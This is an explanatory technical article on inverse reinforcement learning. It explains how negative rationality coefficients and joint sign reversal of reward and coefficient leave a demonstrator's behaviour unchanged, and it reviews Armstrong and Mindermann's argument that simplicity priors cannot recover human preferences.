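# Inferring rewards from demonstrators who act against their own goals: negative rationality coefficients and systematic error in inverse reinforcement learning

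## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and what the rationality coefficient measures

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person or agent wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person or agent whose actions are the data. Engineers use it when they cannot write a good reward function by hand, and researchers have also used it to study animals.

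Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how well the demonstrator pursues it. Seeing someone walk past a café is evidence that they do not want coffee only if people who want coffee tend to go in. Many methods express this assumption as one number, the rationality coefficient β. It is positive for a demonstrator who tends to choose what they value, zero for one who chooses at random, and negative for one who tends to choose the opposite. Most work on IRL allows only zero or positive values. If β can also be negative, the learner (the inference algorithm) can fail to tell whether a demonstrator seeks a state because its reward is high or despite its reward being low.

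### A driver's route home

For a driver going home from work, the state is the stretch of road the car is on, and the action is the turn taken at the next junction. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Each stretch of road brings a reward, usually negative because driving it takes time and fuel. The return is the total reward over the trip, with later steps counting for less: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then driving as well as possible from there. Joining the motorway can have a high Q-value even when the slip road is jammed, because the Q-value also counts the faster driving that follows.

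This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to define the IRL problem, in which an observer sees a policy that came from an unknown reward function and has to infer a reward function as similar as possible to the unknown one. The largest published application of IRL is also in route choice, according to Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Barnes and colleagues fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

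### The Boltzmann model

The usual link between Q-values and behaviour is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)), summing over all actions a′ open in that state.

With only two options, the probability of choosing one over the other is a logistic function of the difference between their values. Suppose option A has value 1 and option B has value 0. The odds of choosing A over B are then exp(β) to 1. At β = 2 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the demonstrator chooses A 88% of the time. At β = 5 they choose A more than 99% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as β grows. At β = 0.2 they choose A only 55% of the time, and at β = 0 value has no influence, so they choose each option half the time. At β = -2 they favour the worse option, choosing A only 12% of the time, and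 this share approaches zero as β falls further.

A demonstrator at β = -2 is as predictable as one at β = 2, because picking the worse option nearly nine times in ten requires responding to which option is worse. The size of β therefore measures how strongly value affects choice, and its sign shows whether the demonstrator favours better or worse options. The name "rationality coefficient" doesn't distinguish between the two, and the usual definitions obscure this by excluding negative values. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for instance, β runs from zero to infinity, and a low value means a person acting at random.

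Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, are an exception. They assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε, then find the maximum-entropy (most spread-out) distribution over choices with that average. The result is the Boltzmann model, with one value of β for each ε. In the A/B example, the average reward is A's share of the choices, so the shortfall is 0.12 at β = 2, 0.5 at β = 0 and 0.88 at β = -2. Jeon and colleagues extend this relation to β = minus infinity, which they label "anti-rational". They motivate the model by satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, but that explanation doesn't fit shortfalls above 0.5, where the person does worse than they would by choosing at random.

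Other justifications leave even less room for a negative β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available. Economists derive the same formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, but what is best depends partly on random influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the observer sees Boltzmann choices, and β is the inverse of the influences' spread, so it cannot be negative. On this reading, someone who picks A 12% of the time prefers B, and no error is needed to explain their choices.

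Even among positive values, choices alone do not determine β, because only the product of β and the difference in value enters the formula. A demonstrator with β = 1 and a gap of 2 between the options also chooses A 88% of the time. Estimating β therefore requires calibration against a reward known in advance, and designers often set the number by hand instead. Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found overestimates particularly harmful. This makes sense because a learner that expects near-perfect choices treats every mistake as evidence of what the demonstrator wants. In the experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slight underestimates also did better than overestimates. Those experiments used four kinds of demonstrator, from random to optimal, so they tested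 errors in the size of β but not in its sign, which are a different kind of mistake.

### Fitting a reward by maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the best-known method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. They collected GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, or features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f, and the task is to find the weights θ.

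One way to infer rewards is to find a distribution over routes whose average features equal those in the data. Many distributions qualify, so the learner takes the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. In a road network, where a turn leads to a predictable place, this makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(θ·f). This is the Boltzmann model with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into the weights θ.

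The other way is ordinary statistical fitting, which chooses the weights that make the observed routes as probable as possible. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed average of that feature minus the average the model predicts. If real trips contain one hard left on average and the current weights predict three, the slope is -2 and the learner lowers the reward for hard lefts. It stops when the observed and predicted averages match for every feature, so the two procedures arrive at the same weights.

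The most likely route under the fitted route-level model covered 78.8% of the distance drivers drove on held-out test trips, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. A turn-level version, which applies the Boltzmann model to each turn using Q-values, covered 77.3%. The two versions assign different probabilities when routes share a beginning. If two of three equally good routes start with the same turn, the route-level model gives each route a probability of one third, while the turn-level model gives one half to the route that starts differently and one quarter to each of the others.

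*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) also showed that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with the same average features as the demonstrator earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without recovering the demonstrator's reward function. But if the demonstrator is anti-optimising, meaning that its β is negative, a learner that matches its features does equally badly.

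### Ambiguities that mostly do no harm

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's founding paper of 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treats as a key difficulty. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so all behaviour is optimal and any demonstration fits. Noise in the demonstrator's choices helps narrow down the reward. With noise, a zero reward predicts that the demonstrator will choose A half the time, so a demonstrator who chooses A 88% of the time rules it out. If β is known to be 2, the 88% also shows that A is better by 1, whereas a demonstrator who always chose A would show only that A is better.

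Several ambiguities remain:

- Added constants. If A is worth 11 and B is worth 10, the gap is still 1 and nothing about the choices changes.
- Positive scaling. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 0, A is still the best option. With β known, the 88% rules this reward out; with β unknown, a β of two thirds makes it fit.
- Reward shaping. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero at the destination, and add γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. For the driver, Φ might measure closeness to home.

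Shaping rewards progress along the way without changing which route is best for the driver. Over a whole trip, each Φ term cancels against the next one, leaving only -Φ of the starting point, so every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. For a closely related model of noisy choice, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many rewards can still be chosen freely once the policy is known. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 rewards to find. The policy determines 20 independent numbers, so 10 rewards remain free, one for each state.

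*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the aim is to compute a best policy for the same environment, but it can cause serious errors in a different one. Suppose a turn leads to either of two roads with equal chance. The learner can raise the reward of one road and lower the other's by the same amount without changing the average, so the data can't reveal the error. If the odds later change, the learnt reward gives the wrong average for the turn. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can recover that reward up to a constant.

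Multiplying the reward by a negative number is not on the list of harmless changes. It turns the best policy into the worst.

### Why early methods assumed competence

The assumption in IRL that the demonstrator acts optimally comes from control theory. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer who sees an optimal controller at work can recover the cost function it minimises, and Ng and Russell kept the word "optimal" in their definition of the IRL problem. The assumption suited engineers who wanted machines to learn skills from experts, since an expert who has agreed to demonstrate a task is presumably trying to do it well. Some assumption about the demonstrator was necessary, and optimality was the simplest.

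The assumption of exact optimality soon proved too strict for real data. Ziebart and colleagues point out that when demonstrations are imperfect, there is often no single reward that makes them both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Adding noise solved that problem, since a Boltzmann demonstrator takes every action with some probability, but it kept the assumption that people tend to act towards their goals. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that the three standard models of behaviour all amount to noisy optimality, and that real human data visibly differ from what these models generate. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still assumes noisy optimality, with β restricted to values of zero or above.

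### Four reasons for choosing badly

Noise is only one reason a demonstrator might fail to choose A. The table lists four demonstrators facing the same two options.

| Case | True worth of A and B to the demonstrator | How they choose | Share choosing A | Option that serves them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 and 0 | β = 0.4 | 60% | A |
| Systematic error | 1 and 0 | β = 2, but they see B as worth 2 | 12% | A |
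| Full reversal | 1 and 0 | β = -2 | 12% | A |
| Different goals | 0 and 1 | β = 2 | 12% | B |

Random noise is the benign case. Ten choices may mislead, but over a thousand A will almost certainly come out ahead.

A systematic error repeats in the same direction, so more data only strengthen the mistaken inference. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the Linda problem as an example. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. A model with a fixed β treats such answers as random errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model noise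 and bias separately, giving each demonstrator a β of at least zero for noise and a distorted version of the true reward for bias.

Full reversal is the extreme form of systematic error because it flips every comparison the person makes. For example, an annotator, who compares behaviours instead of demonstrating one, might read a rating scale backwards and mark the worse of each pair as the better. Someone with different goals, who chooses B because they like it, is not making a mistake. A machine that assumed they were confused and steered them to A would do them a disservice.

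Three of the four demonstrators choose A 12% of the time, so this choice alone cannot distinguish them. Adding a third option, C, worth -1, can identify the biased demonstrator, who merely overrates B and so still chooses A over C 98% of the time. The reversed demonstrator and a person with exactly opposite goals, for whom C is worth 1 and A is worth -1, both choose C over A 98% of the time. Further options of this kind cannot distinguish those two, because changing the sign of both the reward and β (a joint sign reversal) leaves every one of these probabilities unchanged.

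## Why reversing the reward and the coefficient together can leave behaviour unchanged

### One choice

When a choice has no later consequences, the value of an option is its reward R. The Boltzmann probabilities then depend only on the product βR, which doesn't change when both signs are reversed, because (-β)(-R) = βR. A reversed demonstrator and a person with exactly opposite goals therefore make each choice with the same probability. Observing a thousand more choices would give a more precise estimate of the odds but wouldn't favour either explanation.

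*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant of the Boltzmann model in which a person follows it 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. The random answers don't depend on the reward, so reversing the reward and the coefficient together still leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) treats the trade-off between β and reward scale as a matter of units, like counting in cents instead of euros. The same algebra allows a scale of -1, which turns everything the demonstrator wants into something they want to avoid.

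In Pitis's derivation of the Boltzmann model, the monotonicity axiom rules this out by requiring better options to have higher probabilities. Without that axiom, β could be positive or negative. If the odds between two options depend only on the difference d between their values, whatever else is on offer, then the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. The odds must therefore multiply when the differences add, and the function exp(βd) satisfies this for either sign of β. Pitis proposes monotonicity as a rule for how an agent should choose, so a learner that applies the formula to people and keeps β positive assumes that people obey that rule.

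Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, use the identity to interpret negative coefficients. Roughly, a coefficient of 5 describes someone who looks at five randomly drawn options and keeps the best, while a coefficient of -5 describes someone who keeps the worst. Keeping the worst of five options on one ranking is the same as keeping the best on the opposite ranking.

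The ambiguity does not matter if a machine only has to imitate the demonstrator, but Skalse and Abate point out that a machine built to understand someone's preferences must capture their true intentions.

### A sequence of choices

When one choice leads to another, the value of an action depends on what the demonstrator will do later, so the learner has to assume something about those later choices. The soft Bellman model assumes that the demonstrator will make them with the same β as the present one. It consists of two equations:

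Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)), summing over all actions a open in state s.

V(s) is the value of state s before the demonstrator chooses an action, and E is the average over the states the action may lead to. The demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). At positive β, V is a softened maximum of the Q-values. For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, it is 1.06 at β = 2 and 1.00 at β = 10. At negative β, V is a softened minimum, which for the same two actions is -0.06 at β = -2.

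Now take any Q and V that solve these equations, and change the signs of β, R, Q and V together.

- The right-hand side of the first equation becomes -R + γE[-V], which equals -Q, so the equation still holds.
- The right-hand side of the second becomes (1/-β) log Σ exp((-β)(-Q)). The two minus signs inside the exponential cancel and the one in front remains, which leaves -V, so this equation holds too.
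- The choice probabilities depend on (-β)(-Q) = βQ, so they do not change.

Pitis proves that if the discount factor is below 1, the equations have only one solution for each positive β, and the sign change extends this to negative β. So -Q and -V are the only solution for -β and -R. In every state, each action is as likely from one demonstrator as from the other, however long the sequence.

The bonus for having a choice, which Pitis calls the option premium, does not make the two demonstrators behave differently. The premium is the difference between V and the average value of the actions. With two actions worth 0 each, it is 0.35 at β = 2 and -0.35 at β = -2, so an anti-optimising demonstrator counts a choice between equal actions as a loss. But that demonstrator also tends to move to low-value states, so it seeks out states with many options just as strongly as the ordinary demonstrator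 does.

Beliaev and Pedarsani use the soft Bellman model in their method for demonstrators of varying skill. Their proof of how to fit the model absorbs β into the reward, since the likelihood of one demonstrator's data depends only on the product of the two. The sign of β therefore can't be determined from that data, and is fixed by the requirement that β be at least zero.

### When the demonstrator expects to choose well later

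The symmetry is exact because a soft Bellman demonstrator with a negative β foresees their own bad choices. Many methods instead assume optimal behaviour after the current action, as in the driver example, where the Q-value was the return from a turn followed by the best possible driving. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this quantity as Q* and uses it in the Boltzmann model. With a negative β, that model describes someone who chooses badly now but values each action as if they would choose well from then on.

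Suppose a demonstrator can either stop, for a reward of 0, or enter a room and choose between rewards of +10 and -10. Entering has no reward or penalty of its own, later rewards are not discounted, and β is so far from zero that choices are deterministic.

A consistent minimiser, who always chooses the lowest value, would take the prize worth -10 once in the room. Because -10 is less than 0, they enter and take it. A maximiser of the reversed rewards, for whom the same prize is worth +10, also enters and takes it.

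The best prize in the room is +10, so Q* is 10 for entering and 0 for stopping. Someone who picks the action with the lowest Q* therefore stops. After the rewards are reversed, one of the two prizes is still worth +10, so Q* for entering is still 10. A maximiser of the reversed rewards would therefore enter, so reversing the reward and the coefficient together changes the behaviour in this example.

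A maximiser could still choose to stop. Suppose that, for them, stopping is worth 0, the prize originally worth +10 is worth -3, and the prize originally worth -10 is worth -1. Both prizes are worse than stopping, so they stop. If someone put them in the room anyway, they would take the prize originally worth -10, and so would the demonstrator who picks the lowest Q*.

At a finite β, the ordinary explanation must also match the choice probabilities. A small adjustment does this: after reversing every reward, we subtract a penalty in each state equal to the gap between the highest and lowest original Q* there. In the room the gap is 20, so entering now brings a penalty of 20 and a best prize of 10, for a total of -10. Stopping is now better by 10, where it used to be worse by 10. (The start has a penalty too, but it applies whether the demonstrator stops or enters.) A demonstrator with these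 rewards and β = 1 makes every choice with the same probability as the original demonstrator with β = -1. The method works for any reward function in any single environment, because each new Q* is minus the old one plus a number that is the same for every action in that state.

Demonstrators whose β changes from one step to the next fall between these cases. Ortega and Braun's decision trees allow for this by giving each choice its own coefficient. The table compares five demonstrators and gives rewards that would make a maximiser behave identically.

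| Demonstrator | Value they give the room | First choice | Choice in the room | Equivalent maximiser's rewards (stopping, old +10, old -10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises throughout | +10 | Enter | +10 | 0, +10, -10 |
| Minimises throughout | -10 | Enter | -10 | 0, -10, +10 |
| Always picks the lowest Q* | +10 | Stop | -10 | 0, -3, -1 |
| Minimises now, maximises later | +10 | Stop | +10 | 0, -1, -3 |
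| Maximises now, minimises later | -10 | Stop | -10 | 0, -3, -1 |

The last demonstrator makes a sensible first choice, staying out because they know what they would do inside. Their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the demonstrator who always picks the action with the lowest Q*, for whom staying out is a mistake.

Ortega and Braun used the minimising steps differently. In their trees, these steps represent an opponent in a two-player game, who makes the moves that are worst for the player. A chess opponent who does this is making no mistake, because they are pursuing the opposite goal, but the same equation would also describe a player who throws away their own game.

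### Any policy fits a positive coefficient

The stop-or-enter example is a case of a more general result. Cao and colleagues prove that, in the soft Bellman model, any policy that gives every action some probability is consistent with some reward function at any positive β. Write π(a|s) for the observed probability of action a in state s, and choose any function v that gives each state a number. The reward

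R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s′)]

then produces exactly that policy, with v as the value function V.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward of an action the logarithm of its probability divided by β. For a demonstrator who chooses A 88% of the time, β = 2 gives rewards of -0.06 for A and -1.06 for B, so A is better by 1. With β = -2, the same formula gives 0.06 and 1.06, so B is better by 1. Each reward, paired with its β, fits the demonstrator's choices perfectly, and the formula can fit any other mixture of choices equally well.

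Any behaviour, however self-defeating it looks, is therefore consistent with a positive coefficient if the reward can take any value for each state and action. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most current Bayesian IRL methods need the designer to set the coefficient β, so the sign the designer chooses determines the direction of the recovered reward.

### Simpler rewards and new environments

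Assuming that rewards depend only on the state reduces this freedom, but the demonstrator's behaviour can contradict that assumption. If two doors lead to the same room, a state-only reward gives the demonstrator no reason to prefer either, so a consistent preference for the left door rules out every such reward. Under Cao and colleagues' general condition, one set of state values must account for the relative probabilities of all the actions in every state, which usually means far more equations than unknowns.

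But the condition doesn't determine the sign of β. If some state values satisfy it at β, the opposite values satisfy it at -β, and the reversed reward still depends only on the state. The toll method also satisfies the condition, since tolls attach to states rather than actions. Skalse and colleagues find that restricting rewards to states removes or reduces several other ambiguities, such as reward shaping, but they assume β is known and positive.

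Observing the same demonstrator in several environments provides more information. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments determine a soft Bellman demonstrator's reward up to a constant, but this result again assumes a known positive β. A learner that assumed -β would recover the opposite reward, also up to a constant, and that reward would fit the demonstrator's behaviour in both environments equally well.

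A learner that can run any experiment still cannot detect the reversal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments. Assuming that the agent always maximises, they show that a small number of well-chosen environments can reveal a state-only reward up to positive scaling and an added constant. They rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1, so four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the agent were a consistent minimiser, the same procedure would return 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and no experiment would reveal the error. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities of representation, which are only a matter of units, from ambiguities that further experiments can remove. Experiments cannot remove joint sign reversal either, but unlike a change of units, it reverses what the agent is taken to want.

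Observing a demonstrator in new environments can reveal that they pick the action with the lowest Q*, because the toll that disguises this depends on what is available. This demonstrator enters the room when it contains only the -10 prize, since Q* for entering is then -10, but stays out when it contains both prizes. No maximiser with fixed rewards does this. If a maximiser enters for one prize, entering is worth more to them than stopping, and adding a second prize cannot make the room worse because they will choose the better of the two.

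This rules out a maximiser but does not settle the sign of the reward. Suppose someone goes into a bar that serves only coffee but stays out of bars that serve only whisky or both drinks. They might be picking the lowest Q*, with coffee worth -10 to them and whisky +10. Equally, coffee might be worth +10 to them and whisky -10, and they might stay out of the bar serving both because they know they would order the whisky. The two people would order differently in that bar, but neither goes in, so the observer never sees the choice that would distinguish them.

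## Why more observation and simpler explanations do not settle the direction

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation still can't work out what the person wants. They also prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't reveal the sign of the reward.

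### Every reward fits every policy

The proof replaces the Boltzmann model with the more general concept of a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner describes how a person gets from reward to action, including any biases and mistakes. Examples include "always take the best action", "take the best action except in certain states", and a rule that ignores the reward altogether. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a person's behaviour when p(R), the policy that p produces from R, is the policy the observer sees.

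Suppose someone enters a café every evening and walks past a bar. They could still hate coffee and love whisky if their planner outputs "enter the café, pass the bar" whatever reward it receives. That planner fits every other reward equally well, and a similar one exists for any other behaviour. This is the entire proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which they call trivial: for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward to the policy.

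In an environment with two states and two actions in each, there are four possible policies. If a learner considers ten reward functions, and a planner assigns one of the four policies to each, there are 4¹⁰ possible planners, or just over a million. Whichever reward is the true one, exactly a quarter of the planners assign it the observed policy. A learner that starts by treating all planners as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine acting on its guess can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be.

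### Every planner has an opposite

For any planner p, the negated planner -p reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do:

-p(R) = p(-R).

If -p receives the reward -R, the two reversals cancel and -p(-R) = p(R), so whenever (p, R) is compatible with someone's behaviour, (-p, -R) is too. This is joint sign reversal again, but here it does not depend on the soft Bellman equations or any other account of how people choose.

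It even covers the demonstrator who picks the action with the lowest Q*, for whom changing the signs of β and the reward was not enough. Suppose the observer of the bars sees everything this demonstrator does, including ordering coffee in the bar that serves both drinks. The negated planner starts with a reward of +10 for coffee and -10 for whisky, reverses both signs, and then picks the action with the lowest Q*, which is also coffee. This is a strange way to choose, but no observation can refute it because it always produces the same actions.

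In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a person who would be misread in this way. The person has a clear notion of what makes them happy, which an "ultimate happiness measure" could record, but behaves as if minimising their happiness. The cause might be a mental problem or a rule of thumb unrelated to their desires. Because their choices are consistent, an economist can find a preference ranking that explains all of them, but that ranking is the exact opposite of what the person wants.

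### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three pairs that fit any behaviour. They use a "greedy" planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an "anti-greedy" planner, which takes the action with the lowest. The table applies the three pairs to the person who enters the café and walks past the bar, and also lists an ordinary explanation and its negation.

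| Explanation | Café: reward for entering, passing | Bar: reward for entering, passing | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, dislikes whisky | 1, 0 | -1, 0 | Picks the highest |
| Negation of the ordinary explanation | -1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the lowest |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Enters the café and passes the bar regardless |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever was done | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the highest |
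| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever was done | -1, 0 | 0, -1 | Picks the lowest |

All five explanations produce the same behaviour. Under the indifferent one, the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. Under the greedy one, the person's only desire is to do what they already do, so a machine serving them would preserve every mistake they make. Under the anti-greedy one, the person hates every action they take, so the machine should prevent all of those actions.

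### Simplicity in bits

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, usually lets scientists choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points that lie on a line, but scientists choose the line because it is simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program.

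The length also depends on the programming language. Lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language that abbreviates the true planner and reward to a single "0". To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which it takes few bits to write basic operations such as running a planner on a reward, storing a policy as a planner that ignores its input, and putting a minus sign on both halves of a pair. They call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into its negation, or into any of the three degenerate pairs, adds at most c bits.

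Suppose that c is 100 and the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits. A program can run that pair to get the policy, then turn the policy into an indifferent planner with zero reward. This program takes at most 1,000,100 bits, so the indifferent pair is at most 100 bits longer than the simplest one. The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The negation is the true pair with two minus signs added. Adding or removing these signs takes at most 100 bits, so the two pairs differ in length by at most 100 bits, however long the true pair is.

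Under a simplicity prior, an explanation that is ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as likely. Two minus signs should add fewer than ten bits, but the bigger problem is that the shorter explanation can be the wrong one. For someone who seeks coffee, "maximise coffees" is slightly shorter than "minimise minus coffees", so the prior favours the ordinary reading. But if someone avoids whisky, the prior favours treating them as a whisky lover who acts against that goal, because "minimise whiskies" is shorter than "maximise minus whiskies".

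### The part without a proof

The true pair could still be the simplest of all, in which case each degenerate pair would be a slightly longer program that contains it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture instead that any pair that matches human judgements about rationality is well above the minimum complexity, and they give three arguments for this.

Three arguments suggest that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the indifferent and greedy pairs. First, human biases are intricate. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include the size of every such bias, while the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person has no biases. Second, people disagree about what counts as a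 bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, disagreed about which answer was rational. Third, thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple method for inferring desires from behaviour.

The argument from bias is incomplete because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might compute it from their desires and biases, in which case the information about biases would add no length. Similarly, the shortest program for the first million digits of π presumably uses a formula, which also determines every later digit without any added code. Whether the shortest program for behaviour works this way depends on how brains work, and a brain may not contain anything that divides neatly into a planner and a reward.

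A NIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that the submitted version derived its formal result from a strong, unjustified assumption that human biases stay complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The reviewer also complained that the constant separating "simple" from "complex" had no upper bound and might be large. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was plausible, and the final version presents the claim as a conjecture.

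The forum essay *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap. "It wants sugar" explains the wasp's behavior well, but "it wants to be in the trap" does better on accuracy and simplicity combined.

The conjecture hardly matters for the direction of the reward, because even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its negation would be at most c bits more complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann also try measures of complexity that include running time. These seem to penalise the greedy pair, because checking the reward of every action means running the policy once per action. But a planner that can read the reward's source code can avoid this by running the policy only once. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex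 would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. It would also allow the negation of the true pair, since a minus sign adds almost no complexity to either half.

In a note introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's forum version of the argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah considers it only suggestive for the simplicity penalties that machine learning uses in practice.

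The same argument could be made against physics, since a physicist could explain the history of the universe by combining empty initial conditions with laws that merely list every event. One difference is that physicists can set up new initial conditions in a laboratory and observe what happens, whereas nobody can give a person's planner a different reward function and watch the result. Paying people for certain choices comes close, but only if they want the money.

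### Knowing everything about behaviour and nothing about the planner

The theorem holds even when the observer knows the person's complete policy, which covers far more behaviour than any real learner will see. That policy includes how the person would answer any question about what they want. Asking them therefore doesn't help, because the negated planner, paired with the negated reward, produces the same answer.

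Assuming that the observer knows nothing about the planner is very restrictive, and even a weak assumption about it makes some inference possible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a demonstrator who is still learning and whose average shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to shrink towards zero. An observer can then infer the preferred action in each state but, in general, not how the other actions compare. If the learner is a Boltzmann demonstrator, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the demonstrator visits each state. Both results already assume that the demonstrator is working towards their own goal.

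An observer might also examine the person's brain. Philosophers in the 1970s discussed a similar problem called "radical interpretation", the task of working out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Donald Davidson's interpreter starts from facts about behaviour, while David Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts.

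Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which extra facts about how a player decides would help identify her reward. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. If she estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If she judges Bob's hand from his behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to flatter him. But this works only if the observer can tell which part of her brain represents the chance of winning, and that takes interpretation too.

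Armstrong describes another case, in which knowing an agent's full algorithm does not determine what it wants. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips it back. This algorithm is consistent with the switch overriding what the agent wants, freeing it to do what it wants, or changing what it wants.

### What kind of assumption is missing

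Suppose a learner gives β = 2 a probability of 99% and β = -2 a probability of 1%, and considers R and -R equally likely beforehand. After a million observations, it will still give β = 2 a probability of 99%, because a demonstrator with β = 2 and reward R is predicted to behave exactly like one with β = -2 and reward -R. By contrast, someone who starts out 99% sure that a coin is fair will change their mind after a hundred heads in a row, because a fair coin is very unlikely to produce them.

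Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* uses its title phrase for any assumption that separates two planner-reward pairs with the same policy. No observation can show such an assumption to be right or wrong, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward. A reader objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism, and whether the label "normative" fits does depend on what a reward is supposed to be. If Rubinstein and Salant's happiness measure existed, someone could check the sign of β, and a prior over it would be an ordinary guess about a fact. The theorem would still show that behaviour alone can't reveal the sign.

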